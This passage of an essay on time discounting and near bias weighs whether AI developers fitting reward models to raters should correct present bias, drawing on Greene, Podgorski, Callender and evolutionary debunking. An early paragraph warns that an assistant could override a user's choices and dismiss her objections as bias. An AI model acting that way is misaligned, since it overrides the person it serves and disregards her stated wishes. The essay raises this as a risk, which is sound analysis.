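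All science faces a similar problem, since any set of measurements fits infinitely many theories. Nobody concludes that the law of gravity is a choice, because rival theories of gravity usually predict different future measurements, or one is much simpler. The fitness and reversed explanations predict the same future actions and are almost equally simple, but they imply opposite ways of treating the gym-goer. Still, as in science, needing an assumption is no reason to give up. Nobody should take the reversed explanation seriously, and a developer who rules it out isn't imposing a controversial theory of the good life.

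The assumption that the gym-goer's discounting is a mistake is controversial, and an assistant may use it as grounds to take over, so developers who build it in need an argument for it that doesn't rest on her behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that an assistant that models someone as acting against her own rewards can often achieve more of those rewards by overriding her decisions. If the model is correct, overriding the gym-goer gets her fit. If what she wants really does change, the assistant forces her to exercise on an evening when she wants to rest, and it interprets her objections as further symptoms of the bias.

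## Whether discounting one's own future is irrational

Developers who can't show from the gym-goer's behaviour that her discounting is a mistake may hope that philosophers can show it by argument. The attempt goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates compares choosing between pleasures to weighing near and remote ones on the same scale. Philosophers call this view time neutrality. It holds that the timing of a good or bad thing does not in itself affect its value for a person. On this view, every kind of near bias is irrational, including the steady impatience that most economists accept.

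### Three verdicts on the same choices

In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene uses an example to separate the main positions. A volunteer offered one cookie now or two tomorrow takes the one now, mainly because it comes sooner. If the choice were between one cookie in seven days and two in eight, she would wait for the two.

Time neutralists, who include Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Meghan Sullivan and Greene, object to the first answer because she gives up a cookie just to get her reward sooner. Most economists accept that answer on its own but object to the two answers together, because in a week she will face the first choice again and want to reverse her second answer. They accept any constant discount rate, however high. Permissivists, among whom Greene places the philosopher Craig Callender, see nothing irrational in either answer or in giving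 both.

A developer would train a different assistant under each view. The table shows this for the gym plan, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30 and weights of 1/(1 + t).

| What the developer does | Full plan, on Sunday | Exercising, on Monday | Resulting advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes all discounting | +13 | +14 | Buy and exercise |
| Makes it exponential, gamma 2/3 | +1.67 | +4 | Buy and exercise |
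| Makes it exponential, gamma 1/2 | −1.5 | −1 | Don't buy |
| Leaves it alone | +1 | −1 | Buy, then go home |

Both exponential rates come from her own weights, which cut a reward's value by half for the first step of delay and cut the remainder by a third for the second. A developer who wants to make her discounting consistent has to choose one of these rates or some other rate, and the assistant's advice depends on that choice. An assistant that uses her rate for the first step never sends her to the gym, while one that uses her rate for the second holds her to the plan. Requiring consistency therefore doesn't determine which of her preferences the developer should keep.

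The neutralist's correction also applies to fewer preferences than it might seem. Greene cites John Broome's point that economists usually discount things people buy and sell, while philosophers argue about discounting wellbeing. If money earns 5% a year, 100 dollars now will be 105 in a year, so a temporally neutral person would take it over 104 dollars then. A developer who removed every preference for early money would overcorrect, even by Sidgwick's standard.

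### Whether nearness can be a reason

The neutralists' main argument is that nearness in time is arbitrary. They say a rational person's preferences don't respond to differences that give her no reason to prefer one thing to another, and that how soon a pleasure comes is such a difference. Sullivan defends a version of this argument, and Sidgwick and Rawls both held that mere location in time is no reason to care more or less about something.

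The best-known illustration is Derek Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday indifference. He cares about his pains and pleasures as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Parfit objected that this pattern of concern rests on a "purely positional" property and draws an arbitrary line. Neutralists think that near bias has the same fault.

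The comparison is inexact because the man treats a pain at one minute to midnight on Monday very differently from the same pain two minutes later, whereas a hyperbolic discounter's concern declines smoothly with delay. (A quasi-hyperbolic discounter's concern does drop sharply between the immediate and everything later.) But smoothness is a weak defence, because if distance in time is no reason to care less, then neither is a small increase in that distance.

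Followers of David Hume reply that every basic preference is arbitrary in this sense. Hume thought that reason could correct a person's beliefs and her choice of means, but not what she wants for its own sake. On this view, nobody has a further reason for wanting pleasure rather than pain, so the near-biased person needs none for wanting pleasure soon. A Humean can still criticise preferences that conflict with one another or depend on false beliefs. Sullivan presents the ban on arbitrariness as a requirement of consistency, which would make it binding on Humeans too. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, seems right to deny that consistency requires it, since the Tuesday man's preferences are consistent even though they lack a justification.

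Taste in food doesn't refute the neutralist, because someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla usually enjoys it more, and enjoyment is a reason. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays has no similar reason. He is a problem for Humeans, who have to say that neither he nor people biased toward the near future are irrational. Parfit thought the man was so plainly irrational that any theory that denied it must be false, though Sharon Street defends the Humean position. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson take a milder view, on which some grounds for a preference count neither for nor against it, and a preference based on them is permissible by default. If nearness is one of these neutral grounds and falling on a Tuesday isn't, their view still needs to explain the difference.

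The dispute is awkward for developers who use RLHF, because the method treats raters' preferences roughly as Hume did, as needing no justification. Developers don't ask a rater to justify her loyalty to a football club before fitting a reward model to it. A developer who discards near bias as groundless would need to explain why other groundless preferences can be kept.

Parfit, Jeff McMahan and Richard Pettigrew have suggested that a person has more reason to care about a future self who shares more of her memories, beliefs and aims. More distant selves usually share fewer of these, which could justify caring less about them. Podgorski tests this suggestion with a patient, Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and a pill that will take away his memories and change his character for a day. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two if he has it while the pill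 is working. If weaker psychological links made pain matter less, the two-hour operation might be the better choice, which is hard to believe.

Arif Ahmed raises a different objection to the same defence. Links of different kinds fade at different speeds, so anyone who discounted the future in proportion to their strength would not discount exponentially. Suppose that half of a person's links weaken by 50% a year and the other half by 10%. Together they weaken by 30% in the first year but by only 24% in the second. Ahmed also holds that a rational discounter must apply one rule at every date, so he thinks this defence supports a pattern of discounting that makes preferences reverse. Neither argument has much bearing on the gym-goer, because she doesn't become a noticeably different person between Monday and Tuesday.

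### Who does the adding

Neutralists also argue that near bias leads people to give up something they themselves value. Suppose a woman can have 6 units of pleasure today or 10 tomorrow. She agrees that 10 is more than 6 but takes the 6. Greene argues that she prefers a life that is worse by her own standards.

Permissivists accept the arithmetic but question the phrase "by her own lights". The totals 6 and 10 come from giving every day equal weight, as Adam Smith's impartial spectator would when viewing her life from outside. When she chooses today, she halves whatever comes tomorrow, so she compares 6 with 5. Neither calculation contains a mistake. Saying that the first one shows what she really values assumes the neutrality that the argument was supposed to establish.

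The neutralist could insist that rationality requires someone who discounts her future to seek the greatest total for herself. Podgorski answers that this would make too many people irrational, including a painter who gives up comfort for her work or anyone who makes a sacrifice for a friend. A weaker requirement is plausible, that she care to some extent about her life as a whole, but she can meet it and still care about nearness in time. Some neutralists speak of a special "prudential" rationality that considers only self-interest. Podgorski points out that one could equally define a "Monday-prudential" rationality that considers only what happens on Mondays, and that defining a kind of rationality doesn't show that anyone has to obey it. The argument then depends on whether it is legitimate to care about nearness, which was the question about arbitrariness.

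Repeated choices give the charge more force. Suppose the woman faces the same choice on four days running and discounts as the gym-goer does. If she always takes the smaller reward, she gets 6 on each of the four days. If she always waits, she gets nothing on the first day and 10 on each of the next four. Seen from the first day, the habit of waiting is better by

−6 + 4/2 + 4/3 + 4/4 + 10/5 = 0.33

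A person who discounts the future hyperbolically can do worse by always giving in to temptation than by never giving in, as measured by her own discounted sum rather than an outsider's standard. Exercise and saving involve repeated choices of this kind, so many raters with steep hyperbolic discounting may be getting less than they want, even by their own impatient standard.

She would prefer even more to take the 6 today and start waiting tomorrow, but tomorrow she will think the same. The calculation therefore shows that the habit of taking the smaller reward is irrational, but not that taking it on any particular evening is. It also applies only to some kinds of impatience. Someone who halves the value of a reward for each day of delay prefers the habit of taking the smaller reward, however often the choice recurs. This version of the argument supports the economists more than the neutralists.

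### Paying to end up where one began

Economists object to inconsistent discounting because a trader could exploit it. In Podgorski's example, which uses the same weights, the woman is due to receive 6 units of pleasure on Tuesday, and a trader offers to exchange them for 10 on Wednesday.

| Day | Value of 6 on Tuesday | Value of 10 on Wednesday | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 = 3.33 | Pays 0.1 to exchange the 6 for the 10 |
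| Tuesday | 6 | 10/2 = 5 | Pays 0.1 to change back |

She now has the 6 she started with, less two fees. Refusing both offers would have been better by her preferences on Monday and by her preferences on Tuesday, so this argument seems stronger than the complaint about lifetime totals. Even a permissivist can't say that she paid the fees to get something sooner.

A sophisticated agent avoids this loss. On Monday she realises that she would change back on Tuesday, so the first exchange would cost her two fees and bring her nothing. She declines it and keeps the 6. The loss seems to come from naivety about her future choices, so an assistant could remedy it by giving her an accurate forecast of them, without changing her preferences.

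Foresight doesn't fully protect her, though. Suppose she already owns the 10 due on Wednesday, and on Monday the trader tells her that he will come on Tuesday and offer 6 for it, at a fee of 0.1. She knows that she will accept. On Monday the sale is worth 5.9/2 = 2.95 to her, against 3.33 for keeping the 10, so she would pay him 0.2 to stay away. She would then have paid to keep something she already owned, whereas a consistent discounter with the same preference on Monday would turn him down on Tuesday and pay nothing.

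Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden offer a reply that also covers this case. On Monday she can't control what she will do on Tuesday, so she can never choose the whole of the better sequence at once. Each decision is the best she can make at the time, much as two people with different aims may each act sensibly and together waste money. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality governs a person's life over time or only each moment of it, and whether the reply excuses her depends on which view is right.

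The trap also requires her to discount on Tuesday as she did on Monday. If she had become more patient overnight, and taken only a third off for a day's delay, she would have compared 6 with 6.67 and kept the later reward. Someone who discounts for an unknown risk becomes more patient in this way, because she learns from each day that the reward survives. Ahmed thinks a rational person can't let her discounting change with the date, because having lived longer is no reason to care differently about her future. But economists allow two people to discount at different rates, and it is hard to see why they should forbid one person to move from the first rate to the second.

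An even broader worry is that any change of preference can be exploited. Someone who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday will also pay to exchange one for the other and then pay to change back. A woman who puts her career first at twenty-five and her children first at forty might do the same, but few people would call her irrational. Podgorski tries to distinguish her from a near-biased person. At twenty-five she can regard her later priorities as a loss of nerve, but a near-biased person can't so easily disown her later preference, because it expresses an attitude she already has. On Sunday the gym-goer applies the same formula that she will apply on Monday, and it favours exercise only because the effort isn't close yet.

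Podgorski suggests that her mistake is that she is therefore committed to endorsing a self-defeating set of preferences. This requires an account of endorsement, and the obvious ones fail. If endorsing a preference means wanting to have it, she doesn't endorse the whole set, because on Sunday she certainly doesn't want to have Monday's preference. If it means believing the preference is rational, she may endorse the whole set without being irrational, since she may have heard good arguments that exploitable preferences are rational. Still, the calm self who condemns the lapse has the same attitude to time as the self who lapses, which complicates the case for trusting her calm judgement.

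Callender doubts that exploitability matters much when the inconsistency is tiny. His draft paper *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes someone who discounts by 5% in every period except one, when she discounts by 4.99%. She is exploitable in principle, but only if someone is ready to take advantage of a hundredth of a percentage point. This is a fair point, and it suggests that developers should consider the size of a reversal as well as its existence. The gym-goer's reversal is large, and if she is naive, she loses money even without a trader trying to exploit her, because she pays for a membership she doesn't use.

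### One word for several things

The disagreement between philosophers and economists is partly verbal. In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender (2022) observes that philosophers tend to reject discounting the future while economists accept some of it, and argues that the two groups often mean different things by "discounting". A preference can depend on something's date or on how far it is from now. A man who wants champagne on his birthday, an example from Strotz, cares about the date, so his preference needn't change as the birthday approaches. The gym-goer's preference depends on distance from the present, so it can change as time passes.

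An exponential discounter also measures delay from the present, but the passing of time never changes her choices. Callender concludes that exponential discounting is a form of neutrality, because a person's position in time doesn't affect her ranking. In a draft paper, he proves that, given the usual axioms about utility, her discounting must be exponential if her preferences between dated rewards don't change as the present moves and don't depend on the calendar date.

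Greene objects that this cites neutralists in support of a view they reject. Rawls thought people shouldn't discount their wellbeing at all, and quoting him in support of a constant rate is like quoting an anarchist, who wants no taxes, in support of a flat tax. Greene reads Rawls correctly, but Callender's proof still shows that consistency can settle the shape of the discount curve, though not the rate. Callender's draft accepts that justifying a zero rate takes a stricter principle, under which someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer the red car even if it comes in a hundred years and the blue one comes today. He suspects that anyone who defends this principle has to give up Hume's view of preferences.

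They also disagree about "pure" time preferences, which are preferences for an earlier or later date based only on time itself. According to Greene, Callender argues that nobody has them. People age, expect to die and know that plans go wrong, so delay always involves some other consideration, and no real person's time preferences are arbitrary in the way critics claim. Greene replies that it doesn't matter whether anyone's preferences are pure. Suppose someone picks a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it carries a higher risk of food poisoning. The second reason is bad even though the first is sensible, and even if nobody ever chose a shop for the second reason alone. Nearness in time could likewise be a bad reason for a preference that also has good ones.

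Greene is right about the logic, but a practical difficulty remains. Callender's draft compares nearness in time with distance from a baseball ground. A fan who stays home because the ground is too far away minds the traffic, and he would go if he could get there instantly. He has no separate dislike of distance. Greene concedes that experiments haven't shown whether nearness itself affects people's choices. A neutralist developer would have to estimate how much of a rater's preference for 100 dollars today comes from nearness and how much from doubt, hunger or the rent, and then remove only the part due to nearness.

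### Pain that is already over

Neutrality also rules out future bias, the preference for pain to be in the past rather than the future, and many people find this harder to accept than the ban on near bias. In a case adapted from Parfit, a patient wakes on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. She either had two hours of surgery without anaesthetic on Monday or will have one hour of it on Wednesday. Parfit expected most people to think that she should hope she had the longer operation. Neutrality implies that this preference is a mistake, because two hours of pain are worse than one.

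If her relief is reasonable, then when an experience happens can matter, and near-biased people can ask why it is reasonable to care that a pain is past but not that a pleasure is close. Thoroughgoing neutralists reply that neither is reasonable. Many other philosophers condemn near bias but permit future bias, a combination that Latham and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, call normative hybridism.

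Hybridists need a difference between the past and the future that doesn't also exist between the near and far future. Control is one such difference, since nobody can change the past, but people prefer their pleasures to be ahead even when they can't influence them. Some hybridists appeal to the nature of time, but one well-known theory, on which the past and present exist and the future doesn't yet, would seem to make past pain matter more than future pain. Others point out that a person's present self causes her future experiences and not her past ones. Podgorski accepts this but sees no reason why it should make the future count for more, since a teacher doesn't have to care more about her students than about her own teachers.

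The exploitation argument doesn't help hybridists either. Tom Dougherty showed that it also applies to a future-biased person who dislikes risk. Suppose the two operations are equally likely. Before Monday, the patient can take a foul-tasting pill that shortens Monday's operation by ten minutes and lengthens Wednesday's by ten. She accepts because this narrows the gap between the possible totals, from 120 and 60 minutes to 110 and 70. On Tuesday she can take a second foul-tasting pill, which shortens Wednesday's operation by ten minutes but causes ten minutes of pain on Wednesday if she has already had Monday's. She accepts again because she counts only the pain ahead, which would be 60 or 10 minutes with the pill and 70 or none without it. The possible totals are now back to 120 and 60, and she has taken two foul-tasting pills. An economist who condemns the gym-goer for being exploitable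 should be ready to condemn the patient's future bias or her caution as well.

Neutralists have also tried to show that future bias depends on irrelevant features. They suggested that people have this bias about their own pains but not other people's, or about pleasures and pains but not other goods. Latham and colleagues report that recent experiments found neither pattern.

One remaining difference is that near bias regularly leads people to choose the smaller good, whereas future bias seldom affects a choice, because people can rarely trade past pain for future pain. Someone worried about the harm a bias does therefore has a practical reason to correct near bias and ignore future bias, but this doesn't make only near bias irrational. The patient's relief weakens the general claim that position in time can never matter, but doesn't show that nearness matters.

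Future bias can distort ratings that developers collect after the event. Suppose an assistant persuades the gym-goer to exercise when the effort is a burden of 16 and the benefits are worth only 10. Without any discounting, that was bad advice. If she rates it after the effort but before the benefits, and no longer cares about past effort, she will approve. A developer who waited for such ratings in order to remove near bias would replace it with a bias in favour of effort. To apply neutrality consistently, he would have to correct her Tuesday rating as well as her Monday one, and the only ground for doing so would be a theory on which the patient should also hope for Wednesday's operation.

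Podgorski finds none of the theoretical arguments on either side decisive. That leaves the direct impression that some attitudes to time are sensible and others foolish. How far to trust that impression may depend on where the attitudes come from. Greene, for example, completes the case against near bias with an account of how it evolved.

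## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a time preference

Learning where a belief came from can take away the reason for holding it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The pill would have worked whether or not the belief was true, so he has no reason to hold it until he finds other evidence. He still shouldn't conclude that it is false, and in fact one species of baobab does grow wild in north-western Australia.

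Evolutionary debunking arguments replace the pill with natural selection. The causal premise is that selection produced some attitude. The epistemic premise is that selection doesn't track the truth, meaning that selection favoured the attitude because having it helped our ancestors leave descendants, and would have favoured it whether or not it was correct. If both premises hold, the attitude is unjustified, though it could still be correct by luck.

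On Monday evening the gym-goer feels that the effort in front of her matters more than the same effort would next week. If natural selection would have given her that feeling whether or not nearness in time matters, the feeling is poor evidence that it does. This argument requires an explanation of how selection could have produced the feeling, and biologists and economists have proposed several.

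### How much discounting selection explains

In his influential 1994 paper *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers assumes that human time preferences have reached an equilibrium, so that no mutation that changed them could spread. People should then be indifferent between two options that do equally well at passing on their genes.

He applies this to a mother who can use some resources now or invest them for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds at the age her mother is today. Because the ages match, the two women have the same expected number of children still to come. But the daughter carries any particular rare gene of her mother's with a probability of only one half, so the investment has to double to be worth making. If the population is growing at a rate p, later births also make up a smaller share of it, and the investment has to keep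 pace with that growth. With T for the length of a generation in years and i for the annual rate of return that leaves the mother indifferent,

e^(i × T) = 2 × e^(p × T), so i = (ln 2)/T + p

Rogers takes T to be 28.9 years, from Taiwanese records of 1906, and p to be about zero, because the human population hardly grew for most of its history. This gives 0.693/28.9, or about 2.4% a year, which he considers close to real long-term interest rates.

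Rogers also used birth records from nineteenth-century Utah and a standard mortality table to calculate how natural selection would lead a 20-year-old woman to discount later benefits to her survival. She would discount them by about 5.9% a year up to the age of 25, 5.0% from 25 to 30, 1.2% from 30 to 35 and 0.7% from 35 to 40. A benefit at 40 would therefore be worth about 53% of the same benefit at 20. The rates start high mainly because the number of children she can still expect to have falls quickly over these years.

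The economists Robson and Szentes (2008) argued in a comment on the paper that the 2% figure doesn't follow. A mother of 20 waits 20 years for her newborn daughter to reach the mother's current age, while a mother of 30 waits 30. An investment doubles in 20 years at 3.5% a year and in 30 years at 2.3%, so no single interest rate leaves both mothers indifferent. Rogers also values all offspring of the same age equally, although a daughter who receives more from her mother has better prospects than a sister who receives nothing. Robson and Szentes accept the general approach but show that the rate depends in a complicated way on how resources affect survival at each age.

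Even if the figure did follow, it would explain only a small part of the impatience that researchers measure. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people in experiments discounted by about 33% a year on average, though the estimates varied enormously. At that rate, 100 dollars in a year is worth about 75 dollars today, compared with about 98 dollars at Rogers's rate.

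Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, try to close part of the gap. They start from the standard result that selection favours discounting at the death rate plus the population growth rate if each person's risk of death is independent of everyone else's. This is because someone who delays a birth may die first, and the rest of the population grows in the meantime. Data from present-day hunter-gatherers suggest that 1% to 4% of people died each year, depending on age, and long-run population growth was close to zero, so this result accounts for discounting of a few per cent a year.

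But droughts, epidemics and failed food sources affect many people at once. Suppose that in ordinary years 2% of people die and the population still grows by 2%, but once a century a disaster kills 85% of the population. Over the centuries the population hardly grows, and the average death rate is about 2.8% a year. The standard result implies discounting of about 2.8% a year, but selection would favour about 4%, because a couple who delay a birth by an ordinary year fall 2% behind the growing population and run a 2% risk of dying first. The disaster doesn't change this calculation, because it kills the same proportion of every family line, whether its members had children early or late. Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* gives an extreme case in which the population either doubles or dies out. Time preferences make no difference if it dies out, so selection favours those suited to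 doubling.

Shared risk therefore raises the predicted discount rate, but probably not enough to match the rates estimated from real people, which Robson and Samuelson mention can be as high as 12 to 20% a year. With a death rate of 2%, a discount rate of 12% would require the population to grow by about 10% in every ordinary year, whereas present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by a little over 2%.

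A third account is based on the limits of foresight. The anthropologist Brian Villmoare and three colleagues simulated organisms that chose between a smaller, more reliable reward and a larger, less reliable one further in the future. They ran the model for thousands of generations and published the results in 2024, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where Villmoare works. The population didn't choose a later reward that was 50% or even 100% better. The later reward had to be several times as large, and in some cases 20 times.

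If a store of food has a 10% chance of being lost each week, it has only a 35% chance of lasting ten weeks, so it would have to be nearly three times as large as a meal today to be worth as much on average. Villmoare points out that more than 98% of our species' existence came before agriculture and sophisticated food preservation, and that nomadic foragers could hardly have predicted their circumstances more than a few weeks ahead.

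These models make it likely that selection gave people some tendency to discount. They give weaker support to the claim that selection produced any particular discount rate, because their predictions depend on assumptions about prehistoric life that nobody can check directly. Their predictions also differ on how discounting changes with age. Rogers predicts that children under thirteen discount slowly and young adults fastest, while *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discounting is probably U-shaped, with the lowest rates in the middle of life.

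### Where the reversals come from

The gym-goer's problem is that she reverses her preference, which most of these models don't predict. In Rogers's model, the discount rate depends on the woman's age when the benefit arrives, and hardly at all on how far away it is. At 20, she would choose a benefit at 40 over one at 35 if the later one were at least 3.6% larger. At 35, she applies nearly the same 0.7% a year to the same five years, so she makes the same choice. She never reverses her preference, even though her discount rate falls steeply over time. Strotz's result that only exponential discounting rules out reversals doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that people count delay from the present.

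Robson and Samuelson reach a similar conclusion. If disasters affect people of different ages differently, selection can favour discount rates that decline with age. They call this a present bias, but it doesn't imply that people should reverse their choices. A trade-off between having children at nine periods old and at ten is equally good for a lineage whether someone makes it at one period old or at nine, so selection doesn't favour changing it later. The decline also depends on which risks are shared. In their model, the discount rate rises with age instead when the shared risks fall on newborns according to their parents' ages.

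Some evolutionary models do produce reversals. Robson and Samuelson describe one by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, in which a reward may arrive earlier than expected. Robson and Samuelson object that the model treats eating as much as possible in total as the evolutionary goal, without accounting for how eating affects population growth. They also prefer not to assume that selection built the risks of ancestral life into people's preferences when a simpler explanation might do. These objections are reasons to look for alternatives, but they don't prove the model wrong.

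One alternative is that reversals are a by-product of the way animals and people keep track of time. A forager who wants the most food per minute has to count the time she spends walking between bushes as well as the time she waits at each one. Suppose the walk takes w minutes and yields nothing. A reward r that she gets after waiting t minutes gives her r/(w + t) per minute. A reward s that she gets at once gives her s/w, so the two are equally good when

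s = r/(1 + t/w)

This is the hyperbolic formula, with k equal to 1/w. The forager has no impatience, since she only wants to eat as much as she can. In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief and colleagues (2024) analyse such choices more generally and find that hyperbolic discounting is consistent with getting rewards at the highest possible rate. They attribute the bad decisions that people and animals make to giving too little weight to the time spent outside the activity they are considering.

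A mistake like that could produce a reversal. Suppose the walk to each bush takes ten minutes, and the forager can then pick four berries at once or wait three minutes and pick six. Taking four gives her 0.4 berries a minute, and waiting gives her 0.46. If she counts the whole walk when she plans on the path, she decides to wait. If she counts it as only four minutes when she reaches the bush, taking four seems to give her one berry a minute and waiting only 0.86, so she takes the four. Selection could have favoured this rough way of counting time because it usually worked, without ever favouring the reversal.

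If the gym-goer's reversal is an accident of this kind, a debunker can't claim that it helped her ancestors. His argument doesn't need that claim, because an accident is no more likely than an adaptation to track what matters. He could also make the simpler criticism that miscounting ten minutes as four is a factual error, which she can recognise without hearing about evolution. It is uncertain how often miscounts explain reversals over exercise or saving, where people aren't trying to maximise berries per minute.

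### What debunking adds to the case against near bias

Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that philosophers who reject near bias should also reject future bias. Greene treats debunking near bias as only the final part of the case against it.

Debunking makes sense as the last step in a case for temporal neutrality, the view that a benefit's nearness in time is no reason to care more about it. A neutralist who has argued for this view still has to explain why almost everybody feels that nearness matters. If people felt this way because nearness really did matter, the feeling would be evidence against neutrality. Natural selection offers another explanation, since creatures drawn to the nearest meal would have left more descendants whether or not nearness really mattered. Debunking therefore mainly protects the other arguments for neutrality from a piece of contrary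 evidence. Without those arguments, it would leave us unsure whether nearness matters.

The same reasoning applies to future bias. An animal gains nothing by dreading a pain that is already over, so selection can also explain why the hospital patient is relieved to learn that her operation was yesterday. A philosopher who debunks near bias but not the patient's relief needs a further reason to treat them differently. Extending the argument to future bias fits Greene and Sullivan's conclusion, but readers who are sure that the patient's relief is sensible may take the extension as a reason to distrust the debunking.

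Whether selection shaped time preferences independently of what matters depends on which account of discounting is correct. On Rogers's account, a young woman prefers early benefits largely because her fertility will decline. If she doesn't want children, this decline doesn't affect how well her life goes, so her preference does look like the effect of a pill. Rogers even finds that, in a population of constant size, a benefit to the investor herself needs no extra discount for delay once the model accounts for her age.

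Villmoare's account gives debunkers less support. In it, organisms choose early rewards when later ones are unreliable, which is a good reason to prefer an early reward, so to that extent selection tracked something relevant. Debunkers can answer that selection tracked how unreliable the future was for foragers, and that people still feel drawn to an early reward when the later one is certain. This answer is fair, but it changes the objection from one about truth to one about outdated information.

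### Debunking self-interest

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer took debunking further in a 2012 article about a problem that troubled Henry Sidgwick. He thought that reason seemed to support both egoism, the view that each person should pursue her own good, and universal benevolence, the view that she should give everyone's good equal weight. He couldn't show that one should prevail. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution gives us a reason to prefer benevolence. Selection favours creatures that look after themselves, which explains why egoism seems self-evident. It doesn't favour creatures that care as much about distant strangers as about themselves, so the appeal of benevolence must have another source, which they think is reason.

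A critic can point out that the ability to reason also evolved. Defenders can reply that reasoning helped our ancestors because it led them to true conclusions about many things, and that the same ability let them reason about matters with no bearing on survival. People who could work out where the herd would be next week could also do algebra, though algebra did not help them survive. On this reply, benevolence is another thing people can arrive at by reasoning, even though it did not help them survive.

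The same defence may support only part of what time neutralists usually claim. In Robson and Samuelson's models, selection favours discounting even when the future is certain, so the idea that all moments of a life matter equally can't simply be an adaptation. But neutralists usually ask the gym-goer to care equally about all parts of her own life, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer debunk her special concern for that life. If their argument succeeds, her health next spring matters no more than anyone else's, and perhaps she should spend Monday evening looking after her exhausted neighbour's children instead of going to the gym or staying on the sofa. Few people who want to correct present bias are proposing this degree of impartiality between people.

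The lack of an evolutionary explanation is also weak evidence that an attitude is trustworthy. Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to whatever happens to him on future Tuesdays. Selection surely didn't favour this attitude, since he would be careless about injuries one day in seven. If attitudes deserved trust just because selection couldn't explain them, his would deserve a good deal of it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can exclude his attitude because they also require that careful thinkers find an attitude convincing on reflection. But then the case for trusting an attitude depends mainly on that reflection, not on the absence of an evolutionary explanation.

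### Whether a preference has a truth to miss

The pill gave the man a belief about trees, which could be false. It isn't obvious what it would mean for the gym-goer's preference for resting tonight to be false. If someone found out that a pill had made her like liquorice, she would have no reason to stop eating it, because liking liquorice isn't a belief about the world. A Humean would say the same about wanting pleasure soon.

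Debunking therefore seems to need the realist premise that some facts about what is worth caring about don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that it does need this premise. Dale and Saad illustrate the point with etiquette. People's attitudes settle what the rules of etiquette are, so different attitudes would have made different rules correct, and nobody would try to debunk the current rules by showing that history could have produced others.

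Many people who prefer early rewards also believe that the preference is reasonable, and a debunker can challenge that belief instead of the preference. But the debunker still needs a standard of reasonableness that the preference could fail to meet, since otherwise the belief couldn't be mistaken. Greene thinks that the dispute about near bias depends entirely on whether anyone can criticise the content of a preference. If that is right, debunking can't persuade a Humean, because it has to assume that such criticism is possible, which a Humean denies.

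Sharon Street accepts that realism and evolution conflict, but draws the opposite conclusion. In a 2006 article, she presents realists with a dilemma. They may say that selection shaped human values without regard to the independent truth about value, in which case it would be an astonishing coincidence if our values matched that truth. They may instead say that ancestors who grasped the truth had more children. But people who care for their children have more surviving children whether or not it is true that they ought to care for them, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation. Street concludes that there are no such independent truths. On her view, known as constructivism, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values and what follows from them.

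This removes the threat to values in general, including the debunking argument against near bias. If there is no independent truth about how much nearness matters, natural selection can't have led anyone away from it. Street accepts the consequences in a 2009 article that defends Parfit's Tuesday man. If his attitudes really are coherent, including whatever he feels when Tuesday arrives, she thinks he is very strange but not mistaken. His indifference shocks us because we evolved to care about pain on every day of the week.

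On a constructivist view, near bias would be an error only for people whose other values conflict with it, which comes close to letting each person's considered judgement decide. A developer who held this view would have to find out what each person values, but would not need to know how the bias originated. Realists can object, as Parfit did, that this makes it too easy for a preference to count as free of error.

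### What else evolved

Kahane (2011) also warns against using debunking selectively. People pick an attitude they dislike, show that natural selection favoured it, and dismiss it, but selection influenced the attitudes they want to keep just as much. Applied consistently, the argument could discredit every value.

Patience can also have an evolutionary origin. Rogers observes that every animal that builds a nest or digs a burrow gives up something now for a later benefit. Villmoare and his colleagues discuss the western scrub-jay, which stores worms and can return to them in a lean winter. Selection favoured some balance between present and future, not simply impatience, and the gym-goer's plan on Sunday to get fit probably owes as much to her evolutionary history as her wish on Monday to go home. An argument that discredits the wish because it evolved would therefore discredit the plan as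 well.

Evolutionary explanations threaten the neutralist's premises at least as much. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sullivan's book *Time Biases* relies largely on the ban on arbitrariness and on the principle that a rational person prefers her life from now on to go as well as possible. Few attitudes are easier to explain by natural selection than wanting one's life to go well. Selection explains the dislike of pain just as easily, and without that dislike it would hardly matter whether an hour of painful surgery came on Monday or Wednesday.

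One of the main ways debunkers can keep their argument from also discrediting the attitudes they want to keep is to find a relevant difference between those attitudes and near bias, such as independent support. They may say that the belief that agony is bad survives its evolutionary explanation because anyone in agony can tell that it is bad, whereas nothing about a pleasure reveals that it is better for coming today. That difference is plausible, but a Humean will deny that anyone perceives badness in this way, so the debunker must again rely on realism.

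Their other option is to appeal to caution in changing one's mind. Dale and Saad mention that it may be reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn most of our beliefs while still accepting narrower ones. A developer could then debunk near bias without giving up the view that suffering is bad. But this caution gives no reason to target near bias rather than, for example, people's concern for their own distant future. The developer would need other grounds for that choice, and the argument would depend on them.

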